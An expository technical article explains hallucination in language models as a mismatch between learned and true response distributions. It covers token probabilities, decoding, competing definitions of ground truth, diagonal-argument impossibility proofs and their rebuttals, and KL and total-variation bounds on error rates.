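# Hallucination in language models as a gap between learned and true conditional distributions

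## How a language model assigns probabilities, and what a hallucination is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by assigning probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Its output is usually fluent and often correct, but it sometimes contains a statement that sounds right and is false, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, report a typical case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025, they asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that this is a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. The Production Guild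 of Great Britain, which does have these initials, appears in a diagram in the article. The chatbots could acceptably have replied "I don't know" or asked where the user had come across the letters.

One explanation of such replies compares two probability distributions. The learned distribution is the probability p̂(r|c) that the trained model assigns to each possible response r to a prompt c. The true distribution p(r|c) is the one the model ought to match, though "true" could mean more than one thing. If p gives "Perfect Guard Group Buy" zero probability and p̂ gives it some, the model will sometimes produce that phrase, even without a malfunction.

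### Tokens, responses and decoding

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers becomes 27 tokens. Given the context "So long and thanks for", the model in the textbook's illustration assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". After "all" is added to the context, the model computes a new distribution, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77.

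These are probabilities of single tokens, whereas p̂(r|c) is the probability of a whole response. The chain rule of probability connects them. If the response r consists of the tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, then

p̂(r|c) = p̂(w₁|c) × p̂(w₂|c, w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ|c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it.

A birthday shows the rule at work. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a prompt that asks for Adam Tauman Kalai's own birthday in the form DD-MM. Suppose that "15-06" consists of three tokens: "15", the hyphen and "06". Suppose also that the model has nothing to go on and treats all 365 dates alike (29 February can stay out of it). Twelve months have a 15th, so "15" gets 12/365, or about 0.033. The hyphen is certain and gets 1. After "15-" all twelve months are open, so "06" gets 1/12, or about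 0.083. The product is 1/365, or about 0.0027. Now take "31-08". Only seven months have a 31st, so the factors are 7/365, 1 and 1/7, and the product is 1/365 again. The two opening tokens have quite different probabilities although the two dates are equally probable. (A full calculation has one more factor, the probability that the response stops there. It is 1 here, because the format leaves nothing to add.)

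Producing text one word at a time does not by itself explain hallucination, because the chain rule holds for any distribution over texts. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and nobody takes that to explain their errors. An early token can still do damage. Once "31-" has been written, only seven months can follow, and *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a survey by Brunello (2026), lists "snowballing", in which one poor token compromises the sequence that follows, among the causes of hallucination. But p̂(r|c) already includes this effect, so we still need to explain why p̂(r|c) gives probability to false responses.

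A program can turn the probabilities into text in two basic ways, sampling and greedy decoding. In sampling, the program picks the next token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" follows "So long and thanks for" in about 44 runs out of 100. It adds the token to the context and draws again from the new distribution, so the same prompt can yield different responses. In greedy decoding, which Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Text Generation* as the simplest strategy, the program takes the most probable token at every step. The response is then the same every time, but it may not be the most probable response overall, because that response may start with a less probable token.

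The choice between sampling and greedy decoding affects how often a model errs. If p̂ assigns 0.6 to the right birthday and 0.4 to wrong ones, sampling produces a wrong date in 40% of runs, while greedy decoding never does. If p̂ instead assigns the 0.6 to a single wrong date, greedy decoding errs every time.

### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities come from training. A model contains a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm goes through a vast body of text and adjusts the parameters so that the token that really comes next receives more probability. The quantity that it minimises is the cross-entropy,

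L(p̂) = −Σ p(x) log p̂(x),

where the sum runs over all texts x and p(x) is the probability of x in the source that the training text comes from. (The excess of this quantity over its lowest attainable value is the KL divergence.) Since nobody can write p down, training uses the average of −log p̂(x) over the texts actually collected.

The formula has no term for truth. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, pretraining data consist of examples of fluent language, without labels marking statements as true or false. A model can still learn many facts this way, because facts help with prediction. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the prompt is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a cue for the answer. "Charles" is a probable next token, and "Darwin" is probable after it, because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers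 and a good deal about Darwin. A correct answer is therefore often also a likely continuation, and hallucination arises when the likely continuation is incorrect.

Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then turn into an assistant through post-training. One part of post-training is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions paired with suitable responses. Other parts adjust the model towards responses that people prefer, or reward it for solving problems. The resulting model still assigns a probability to every token, so it still has a learned distribution p̂(r|c), but p̂ is no longer meant to imitate the corpus. If an assistant declines to guess a date where a web page would have given one, it has moved away from the distribution of web text, and most users would call that an improvement. The chatbots that answered the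 question about PGGB had all been through post-training, and one of its goals is often to reduce hallucinations.

### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". To express this in terms of probability, we can divide the plausible responses to a prompt into a valid set V, which contains the acceptable responses, and an error set E, which contains those with at least one falsehood. The error rate, p̂(E), is the probability that a response sampled from the model falls in E. An abstention such as "I don't know" belongs to V because it makes no factual claim. For the birthday prompt, V contains the right date and the abstention, and E contains the 364 other dates.

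This definition does not distinguish degrees of error. It puts a ten-page biography with one wrong year in E along with a biography that is entirely invented. Kalai and colleagues grant in their 2025 paper that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for long answers. The definition also cannot handle a prompt whose meaning depends on something the user left unsaid. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, a reply about mobile phones may be true and still miss the question.

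The definition also leaves out confidence, which many descriptions of hallucination include. "Confident" can mean that a reply states a date without hedging, or that the value of p̂ is high. A reply can be confident in the first sense but not the second. A program that samples "15-06" from a distribution with 1/365 on every date prints the same characters as one that gives "15-06" a probability of 0.99, so a reader who sees only the reply cannot tell them apart.

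Another common definition takes a hallucination to be any output without support in the training data, rather than a plausible falsehood, and the choice affects which outputs are counted. If the training data contain no errors, every factual error is also unsupported, so Kalai and colleagues can apply the lower bound on errors in their 2025 paper to both definitions. With real data, an output can meet either definition without meeting the other. A model that guesses a birthday missing from its training data will be right about once in 365 tries, and that correct answer is a hallucination only in the sense of being unsupported. If the model repeats a popular myth that has plenty of support in the data, the output is a hallucination only in the sense of a plausible falsehood.

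An older division separates intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. In Brunello's survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text the model was given. For instance, the source says that apples can be green, yellow and red, and the response says that they can only be blue. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that cannot be verified from the source, such as "All apples are delicious!" The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues defines the terms differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt, and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or external reality. So a statement that is an extrinsic hallucination in Brunello's sense may well be true.

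Their example of the intrinsic kind is the question of how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, to which the answer is 1. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The prompt contains everything needed for the right answer, but the model receives the word as tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. Claude's expansion of PGGB is an error of both kinds, because it is false and has no word beginning with B.

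Brunello also reports a broader category, the faithfulness hallucination, which covers any failure to follow the instructions or the context. For example, if a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris, the reply is true but doesn't follow the instruction. Brunello concludes that the field lacks a quantitative definition of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues avoid the dispute over definitions by proving their results for an abstract error set E, so the results hold whichever outputs a reader counts as errors. This is sensible for mathematics, but a measured hallucination rate still depends on which outputs the people measuring it include in E.

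Some errors are not hallucinations. "Greatings. How kan eye help?", a sample error in Kalai and colleagues' article, belongs in E if E is the set of all bad outputs, but it asserts nothing false. Modern models seldom make spelling errors, since spelling, unlike birthdays, follows regular patterns that a model can learn from other words.

Fiction is a different kind of exception. When a user asks for a short story, an invented birthday for a fictional character is not an error. The same sentence can therefore belong to V for one prompt and to E for another, which is one more reason to define everything relative to the prompt c.

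### One birthday and three faults

A birthday is a convenient test case because it has few possible answers, only one is right, and it can't be worked out from other facts about the person. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to give a date only if it was known. In three attempts, the model returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

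At least three faults can produce answers like these. The first is that the date may never have been in the training data. If the model then spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, any date it produces is wrong with probability 364/365, or about 99.7%. Shifting probability from one date to another would not help, because no date is more likely than the others to be correct. The error rate falls only if some of the probability goes to "I don't know".

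A model can also give a wrong date more probability than the right one when the right date is in its training data. Suppose it assigns 0.30 to the person's actual birthday, 0.45 to the birthday of someone with the same name, and the rest to various other dates. Sampling will then return the namesake's birthday more often than the right one. In this case the error comes from how the model learned from the data rather than from missing information.

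Overconfidence means assigning too high a probability to an answer, and it can occur even when the model ranks the right birthday first. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to its top date for each of a thousand people and is right for 600 of them. If those probabilities were accurate, it would be right for about 950. Overconfidence can be detected only over many answers, because an answer with a probability of 0.95 will sometimes be wrong. It can also accompany either of the other faults, as when a model gives 0.95 to an arbitrary date for a person who appears nowhere in its data.

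DeepSeek-V3's three replies were all different, which gives a little evidence about which fault was at work. If p̂ had put 0.9 on a single date, three independent samples would all differ less than 3% of the time, so extreme overconfidence in one date is unlikely. The replies also suggest that abstention had little probability, even though the prompt practically invited it. But three samples are very few, and without a search of the training data nobody can say whether Kalai's birthday was missing from it or present but outweighed.

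## What the true distribution is

Cross-entropy compares p̂ with the distribution that produced the training text, so that is the true distribution during pretraining. People who call an answer a hallucination usually judge it by a different standard, such as the facts or what a good assistant would have replied. The literature contains at least five candidates for p, and an answer can be a hallucination under one and acceptable under another.

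### Five candidates

The most literal candidate for the true distribution is the frequencies in the text from which developers draw the corpus. Suppose that, of every 100 writers who take up the question whether people use only a tenth of their brains, 70 answer no and 30 answer yes. Then p(no|c) = 0.7 and p(yes|c) = 0.3, although the claim is a myth. The frequencies also depend on where the text comes from. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that technical statements may be more common in scientific articles than on Reddit, while the reverse may hold for personal statements. A developer who doubles Reddit's share of the corpus therefore changes p even though the facts stay the same. The conditional probability p(r|c) is the frequency of c followed by r, divided by the frequency of c, so it is undefined (zero divided by zero) for the many prompts that nobody has ever written.

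Kalai and colleagues assume a source in which no text contains a falsehood, so p(E) = 0. This assumption favors the model, because real corpora contain errors, which they acknowledge and expect to make the model err more. The source can still include truthful text by people who don't know the answer. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, p gives the right answer probability α and "I don't know" probability 1 − α. If α = 0.7, three in ten writers say they don't know the date.

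Two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala, had published a variant in 2024 that needs no separate error set. As Das and Srivastava restate it, a source defines a probability distribution over a finite set of statements. The facts are the statements with probability above zero (the support of the distribution), and every other statement is a hallucination. If the source is Wikipedia, a model hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, whether or not the statement is true.

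A third candidate replaces the distribution with a function. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) assumes a ground truth function f, where f(s) is "the only correct output" for the input s. We can read f as a distribution that gives f(s) a probability of 1 and every other output 0. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this by giving each query q a set F(q) of acceptable responses, with one member for some questions and many for open-ended ones. F(q) is the same as the valid set V. It separates good responses from bad ones but gives no probabilities, so many distributions fit it. It also contains strings rather than meanings, and Li and colleagues concede that a correct answer in unlisted wording would count as a hallucination.

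The fourth candidate is the behaviour of an ideal assistant. Du, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Attributing the Hallucination of Large Language Models via Association Analysis*, define hallucinations as outputs that violate human instructions, and write the condition as

P(Y*|C, I, T) ≠ P(Y|C, I, T).

Here Y is the ideal output, Y* is the model's actual output, C is the context (for instance the earlier dialogue), I is the instruction and T is the task. Du and colleagues use this definition because users sometimes want untrue text, and not only in fiction. In a logic exercise, for example, a user may start from a false premise such as "Insulator can conduct electricity" and ask what follows. Such text has a low probability in the corpus, and Du and colleagues argue that pretraining therefore pulls the model away from the user's request. For post-trained models, the ideal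 assistant's output is a better standard than corpus frequencies, since developers no longer want those models to imitate the web.

The fifth candidate is what an ideal reasoner would believe after reading the training data. The reasoner starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each way the world might be, updates it on the data X, and averages:

p(r|c, X) = Σ P(w|X) p_w(r|c),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w and p_w is the distribution of responses in world w. For a birthday missing from the data, 365 worlds differ only in the date and nothing in X favours any of them, so each date gets 1/365. Kalai and Vempala make an assumption of this kind about every statement outside the corpus: given the corpus, all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. They use the resulting posterior to work out how probable a hallucination is, rather than as a target for the model.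 As a target it has the merit that a learner could in principle reach it. But two reasoners with different priors would arrive at different "true" distributions, and the data cannot settle which prior is right. Bowen Xu, who is not among the authors of the 2024 paper, makes a related point in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). He draws on the "no free lunch" theorem of machine learning, by which no way of extending past data to new cases is better than another unless we assume something about the new cases.

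### The candidates on five prompts

The table applies the candidates to five prompts, with the error-free source split into its two versions. A response counts as a hallucination if the candidate gives it zero probability or, where there is a separate error set E, if it belongs to E. Otherwise it passes. "Sound" means the candidate sorts true and false answers as most users would.

| Candidate for p | A birthday nobody has published | A popular myth | "Name an animal" | A fact that changed after training | A request for fiction |
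|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies in the source | The right date counts as a hallucination (p is undefined if nobody wrote the question) | The myth passes | Sound for animals that occur in the source | The outdated answer passes and the new one counts as a hallucination | A new story counts as a hallucination |
| Error-free text, with a separate error set E | Sound | Sound | Sound | Sound only if E is up to date | Sound if E depends on the prompt |
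| Error-free text, with the support as the facts | The right date counts as a hallucination | The myth passes if the source contains it after all | Sound for animals that occur in the source | The outdated answer passes and the new one counts as a hallucination | A new story counts as a hallucination |
| One correct output per input | "I don't know" counts as a hallucination | Sound | Every animal but one counts as a hallucination | Sound only if f is up to date | Every story but one counts as a hallucination |
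| Ideal assistant | Depends on what the assistant knows | Sound | Sound | Depends on what the assistant knows | Sound for stories, but a true reply that isn't a story counts as a hallucination |
| Posterior from the training data | All 364 wrong dates pass | The myth passes | Sound | The outdated answer passes | Sound |

The separate error set E works best, but only because someone has already sorted the responses into true and false. The distribution p is not used in that sorting. This is fine in a theorem, where E can be any set, but it doesn't help someone find out whether a given answer is false.

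The changed fact is a problem in nearly every row of the table. Bowen Xu would exclude it because he classifies such errors as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination. His example is a system that learned that the capital of China is Chang'an, which was once true. The distinction makes little difference to a user who gets the old answer today. We could make the date part of the prompt, so that "Who is the prime minister?" has one set of valid answers in March and another after an election in June. This fixes the definition, but a model whose data end in March still has no data for learning the June distribution.

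The ideal assistant's answer about the unpublished birthday depends on what we assume it knows. If it knows everything, it gives the date, and a model that replies "I don't know" falls short of the ideal. If it knows only what the training data contain, it abstains, and even a correct guess departs from the ideal. Li and colleagues accept a similar consequence. They call a response a "procedural hallucination" if every statement in it is true but the model reached it by faulty reasoning or without support in its training data, because its correctness is a coincidence. The lucky birthday guess fits this definition. Calling it a hallucination is a reasonable judgment of the model's reliability, but anyone who grades the answers against a birth register will mark the guess correct.

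### Why a difference from p is not enough

Taken literally, the formula of Du and colleagues counts any difference between the two distributions as hallucination. No trained model matches p exactly, because it learns from a finite sample of text and a standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability, including tokens that have zero probability under p. So every model would hallucinate on every prompt, even a model that answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" in 999,999 cases out of a million. The definition therefore can't be used to distinguish reliable models from unreliable ones.

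A model can also differ from p without producing falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give two examples of models that differ from p and never make errors. One always answers "I don't know", and the other reproduces a random text from an error-free training set. Similarly, suppose the prompt is "Name an animal" and p gives 0.5 to "dog", 0.3 to "cat" and 0.2 to "horse". A model that swaps the values for "dog" and "horse" is far from p, but all its answers are still animals. A model can even differ from p by being more accurate. If p gives 0.7 to the right birthday and 0.3 to "I don't know", a model that always gives the right date does not match p, but its answers are not hallucinations.

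A model that matches the true distribution perfectly can still produce falsehoods, except under the error-free candidates for that distribution. If it reproduces the source frequencies exactly, it will state the myth about brains as fact in 30 replies out of 100. If it matches the posterior exactly and must name a date, it will almost always get an unpublished birthday wrong. When p(E) = 0, a perfect match rules out errors, but Kalai and colleagues describe the perfect predictor as one trained on infinite error-free data.

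The harm from misplaced probability depends on where it goes. Moving 0.3 from "dog" to "horse" does no harm, but moving 0.01 from the right birthday to a wrong one makes one reply in a hundred false. A workable definition of hallucination therefore has to mention E, and the difference between p̂ and p can then explain why the model assigns any probability to a falsehood.

In practice Du and colleagues do much the same. In one of their tasks, they took the titles of Wikitext articles, kept the rarest tenth and asked models to describe what the terms referred to. Human annotators then checked whether each description was correct, which gave each output a label of 0 or 1. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to these labels to see how the chance of a hallucination varied with factors such as the rarity of a term. They never estimated either side of their inequality, which describes their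 ideal. The error set came from the annotators' judgements.

### The diagonal argument

The single-answer function f describes ordinary questions poorly, but Xu and colleagues base a theorem on it. They claim to show that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models, whatever the architecture, training data or prompt.

They treat a language model as a total computable function, a program that stops and returns one output for every input string, as a model with greedy decoding does. Training changes the program, so each model has a series of states: untrained, after one example, after two, and so on. They also consider computably enumerable sets of models, meaning sets whose members can all be listed one after another by some program. All current models belong to such a set because they run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the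 input's length.

The proof first lists all the states of all the models in a single sequence. The state of model i after j training examples gets position k = (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j, so model 1 after two examples is at position 8. No two states share a position. The states in this order are called ĥ₀, ĥ₁, ĥ₂ and so on, and all possible prompts are listed as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Together they form a table with a row for each state and a column for each prompt. A corner of it might look like this, with invented entries and the truth f in the last row.

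| | s₀: capital of France? | s₁: 3 + 8? | s₂: symbol for gold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ĥ₀ | Paris | 12 | Au |
| ĥ₁ | Lyon | 11 | Ag |
| ĥ₂ | Paris | 11 | Au |
| f | Parit | 12 | Av |

The last row comes from the diagonal. For each i, the proof makes the correct answer to sᵢ a string different from ĥᵢ's answer. For example, advancing the last character changes ĥ₀'s "Paris" to "Parit", ĥ₁'s "11" to "12", and ĥ₂'s "Au" to "Av". In symbols, f(sᵢ) = Δ(ĥᵢ(sᵢ)), where Δ is any computable rule that returns a string different from its input. Every state ĥₖ is therefore wrong about sₖ. The function f is computable, since we can find f(sᵢ) by running ĥᵢ on sᵢ and applying Δ to the result.

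The construction so far guarantees only one failure per state. A second theorem strengthens it by requiring f(sᵢ) to differ from the answers of all the states from ĥ₀ to ĥᵢ. In the example, f(s₁) can be neither "12" nor "11" but could be "13". ĥ₀ is then wrong about every prompt, and ĥₖ is wrong about the infinitely many prompts from sₖ onwards. A third theorem applies the same reasoning to any single computable model, whose states form their own list, so each model has its own f.

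The proof is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than the paper's title. For any list of models, the proof uses the models' own answers to construct a world in which they all fail. In the example, the capital of France in that world is "Parit", so the proof doesn't show that the models fail in a world where the capital is Paris. Xu and colleagues apply the result to the real world by saying that their formal world is part of it, but that is the point in dispute, because the real world may not contain the particular f that defeats a particular model.

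"Hallucination is Inevitable" gives better evidence in its list of computationally hard problems. Suppose a user asks for every string of length n that can be made from two letters. There are 1,048,576 strings for n = 20 and more than a trillion for n = 40, and no polynomial-time program can write them all out as n grows. A user could really type such a prompt, and its true answer doesn't depend on the model. A model that tries to answer will be wrong, but it could decline instead.

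The theorems also give no failure rate. A model that errs on infinitely many inputs could err on half of all users' questions or on none that anybody will ever ask. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, nevertheless takes the result about infinitely many inputs to imply that hallucinations are "a persistent challenge across a vast range of inputs for any LLM". A diagonal argument can't show this, though it may be true of today's models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that, because their ground truth is deterministic, the paper offers little insight into probabilities.

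### A program that never errs

Kalai and colleagues counter the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a simple machine. It has a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for well-formed sums such as "3 + 8". It replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the machine never gives a false answer.

This machine is a total computable function, so the diagonal argument applies to it. The argument works only because f can differ from "I don't know" and can make 3 + 8 equal something other than 11. Once we include abstention in the valid set and hold arithmetic and chemistry fixed, the machine doesn't fail on any input. Xu and colleagues accept part of this in their discussion, where they write that a model which never answers never hallucinates. They limit their conclusion to useful models, which eventually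 answer a question from outside their training data and so "will hallucinate in some formal world". The calculator also answers sums that nobody has entered in the database, and its answers are wrong in some formal world, but that is no reason to distrust them in ours.

They also exempt from the third theorem models with external knowledge, such as those that use search engines, because these models learn about f from sources other than training examples. A chatbot with a search tool is still a computer program, but the theorem does not apply to it because its answers depend on f, so nobody can write down the answers and then choose f to contradict them.

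The machine's weakness is that it can do very little. Bowen Xu agrees that "I don't know" should not count as an error, but he objects to abstention as a general cure. A system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x*2=x+x" should be able to work out 1*2, he argues, and should not decline merely because the question is missing from its records. He is right that a pure lookup table would be a disappointing assistant. But his example is one in which the answer follows from what the system knows, and a program could derive such answers and still abstain on birthdays. The harder cases lie in between, where the evidence points to an answer without settling it, and there a system that never guesses must give up some answers that would have been right. (The base models of the previous section cannot take this way out so easily, because pretraining pushes them towards the distribution of text.)

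### Infinitely many failures with a tiny probability

Bowen Xu also objects that real prompts have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and a system with enough data and resources could memorise an answer to each. This rules out the theorem's assumption of infinitely many prompts, but memorising every answer is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

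Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, leave the infinity in place and ask how probable the failures are. They give each input s a non-empty set F₀(s) of acceptable outputs. This deals with "Name an animal", and also with questions that have no yes-or-no answer. Asked whether the continuum hypothesis is true, for example, a model can acceptably reply that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it. The hallucination probability of a model h is then

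HP(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S)),

where S is a prompt drawn at random from the distribution μ of prompts that the model will receive.

They first prove a stronger version of the negative result: there is a single F₀ on which every computable model fails infinitely often. No program can compute acceptable outputs for this F₀, since that program would itself be a model without failures. They then prove that, given enough data, some training procedure can bring the hallucination probability as close to zero as we like, with probability as close to one as we like. This holds for every F₀, including the one in the negative result.

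The two results are compatible because an infinite set of prompts can have a tiny probability. The state ĥ₂₀ from the second theorem above is wrong about every prompt from s₂₀ onwards. If it is right about the twenty earlier prompts, and users ask s₀ with probability 1/2, s₁ with probability 1/4, s₂ with probability 1/8 and so on, then the infinitely many failing prompts have a total probability of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues compare this with data compression, where engineers accept a method that fails on many messages if those messages almost never occur.

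The proof uses a training procedure called a "rote memorizer". It stores every training prompt with its answer, returns that answer when the prompt comes up again, and otherwise returns an empty string. Very long prompts are rare, and only finitely many prompts are short, so with enough examples nearly every prompt users send will already be stored. The proof assumes that training prompts come from the same distribution μ as users' prompts and that every stored answer is acceptable, though it would be enough for the most frequent answer to each prompt to be acceptable. To know in advance how many examples are enough, we also need a bound on how common long prompts are.

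For an alphabet of 27 symbols and a cut-off at 20 characters, Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was trained on something over 10¹³ tokens. They show that in the worst case no other algorithm does much better. They assume nothing about F₀, so the answer to one question may give the learner no information about the answer to another. Real languages have regularities, and stronger assumptions would reduce the amount of data required. The memorizer serves only to rebut the claim that computability theory explains the hallucinations people encounter in practice. If a chatbot invents an expansion of PGGB, Suzuki and colleagues would attribute the error to its data or algorithm, and the diagonal argument gives no reason to disagree.

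Bowen Xu accepts this result for what he calls a closed world, where future questions and answers resemble past ones. He thinks that a general intelligence has to work in an open world, and illustrates the difference with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same hour every day and still expects to be fed on the day it is slaughtered. Likewise, the memorizer keeps returning the former prime minister's name after an election. More examples from before the election would not help, because the proof depends on μ and F₀ being the same in use as in training.

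## How the size of the gap relates to the rate of false answers

Once we have chosen a true distribution p, we can use its distance from p̂ to put an upper bound on the error rate p̂(E). Total variation bounds the error rate directly, and KL divergence, which pretraining reduces, also gives a bound. A model's error rate can be far below these bounds, and for long responses they are so high that they rule out almost nothing.

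### Cross-entropy and the KL divergence

Take a single prompt c, and write p(r) for p(r|c) and p̂(r) for p̂(r|c). If we add and subtract p(r) log p(r) in each term of the cross-entropy, it splits in two:

−Σ p(r) log p̂(r) = −Σ p(r) log p(r) + Σ p(r) log [p(r)/p̂(r)].

The first part is H(p), the entropy of p. It measures how varied the true responses are and doesn't depend on the model. The second part is the KL divergence, KL(p‖p̂), which is never negative and is zero only when p̂ equals p. With natural logarithms, all these quantities are in nats.

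For "Name an animal", p gave 0.5 to "dog", 0.3 to "cat" and 0.2 to "horse". A model that swaps the values for "dog" and "horse" has a cross-entropy of 1.30 nats, made up of an entropy of 1.03 and a KL divergence of 0.27. Even a perfect model has a loss of 1.03 nats, because the next writer could name any of the three animals.

Since training can't change H(p), lowering the cross-entropy means lowering the KL divergence. As *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) points out, this holds for supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations as well as for pretraining. The two stages use the same loss and differ only in their data, so each moves the model towards a different p.

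### Total variation

Total variation, TV(p, p̂), is the largest difference between p̂(A) and p(A) for any set A of responses. The error set E is one of these sets, so the difference on E can't be greater than the largest difference, and therefore

p̂(E) ≤ p(E) + TV(p, p̂).

By the same reasoning, p̂(E) is at least p(E) − TV(p, p̂). If 30% of the source's replies state the myth about brains and the total variation is 0.05, the model will state it in 25% to 35% of its replies.

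Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and p̂ over all responses. For the model that swaps "dog" and "horse", this is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, describe the same quantity as distinguishability. If a judge sees one response that is equally likely to come from p or from the model and must say which, the best possible judge is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2, or 35% here. The inequality gives an upper bound of 30% on this model's rate of false answers, but its actual rate is zero.

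### A ceiling from the KL divergence

If the source is error-free, so that p(E) = 0, the KL divergence also gives a ceiling. We can write the model's probability for a valid response as p̂(V) × p̂(r|V), where p̂(V) is the probability that the response is valid at all and p̂(r|V) is the probability of r among the valid responses. Because p is zero outside V, only valid responses contribute to the sum:

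KL(p‖p̂) = Σ p(r) log [p(r) / (p̂(V) p̂(r|V))] = −log p̂(V) + Σ p(r) log [p(r)/p̂(r|V)].

The last sum is itself a KL divergence, between p and the model's distribution over valid responses, so it can't be negative. It follows that KL(p‖p̂) ≥ −log p̂(V). Since p̂(V) = 1 − p̂(E), we get

p̂(E) ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(p‖p̂)).

The loss thus has one term for the total probability of errors and another for the choice among valid responses. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to make models' answers more varied, similarly splits its training loss into one term for the total probability of a set of correct answers and another for the choice among them.

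The two terms can differ greatly in size. Suppose a model moves 5% of its probability onto errors and takes it from all valid responses in proportion. The second term is then zero, and the KL divergence is −log 0.95, or 0.051 nats. A second model never errs, but it gives only 0.01% to a valid answer that has 5% under p, and it spreads the difference over the other valid answers in proportion. Its KL divergence is

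0.05 × log(0.05/0.0001) + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.9999) ≈ 0.311 − 0.049 = 0.262 nats.

So the omission adds about five times as much loss as the inventions, even though the total variation is about 0.05 in both cases. If the second model gave the valid answer zero probability, its loss would be infinite. A model that can't distinguish the valid responses from the false ones among many candidates can therefore achieve a lower loss by giving some probability to all of them.

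The ceiling is useful for short answers. By the chain rule, the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the average gaps at each token. At 0.01 nats per token, a three-token birthday has a gap of 0.03 nats, so at most 3% of the dates can be wrong. At the same gap per token, a 500-token response has a total gap of 5 nats and a ceiling of 1 − exp(−5), or 0.993, which barely limits the error rate. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% over 500 tokens, the gap would have to be about 0.0001 nats per token. The true error rate may be far below the ceiling, because the model may differ from p mainly in style, for example by using "however" too often while getting every date right.

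Errors can also be concentrated on a few prompts even when the average gap is small. Suppose the gap is 5 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the others. The average gap is then 0.05 nats, which limits the average error rate to at most 4.9%. But on the prompt with the 5-nat gap, up to 99.3% of the responses can be false.

### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence changes if we swap the two distributions. The forward version, KL(p‖p̂), averages over responses drawn from p, while the reverse version, KL(p̂‖p) = Σ p̂(r) log [p̂(r)/p(r)], averages over the model's responses. The table compares the measures for four models responding to "Name an animal". The third model outputs "teapot" in 5% of its replies and otherwise matches p.

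| Model | Error rate | Total variation | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps "dog" and "horse" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Always says "dog" | 0 | 0.50 | infinite | 0.69 |
| Says "teapot" 5% of the time | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | infinite |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The only model that errs has the smallest gap by two of the three measures, while the model that always abstains has the largest possible gap. The model that recites an error-free corpus is also far from p, because it gives zero probability to every valid response missing from the corpus. Its forward KL is infinite if any such responses exist, and its total variation is at least their combined probability under p. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that the abstaining and reciting models both fail at density estimation, the task of matching p.

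*MixCE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls forward KL "zero-avoiding" because minimising it prevents the model from giving zero probability to anything that occurs in the data. Reverse KL is "zero-forcing" because minimising it drives p̂ towards zero wherever p is zero. Forward KL therefore makes the model cover any faulty training texts too. Fine-tuning on a small set often has the opposite effect. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that cross-entropy then encourages a model to concentrate on the few responses it has seen and ignore other plausible ones. The loss only penalises the model for leaving out responses that are in the data.

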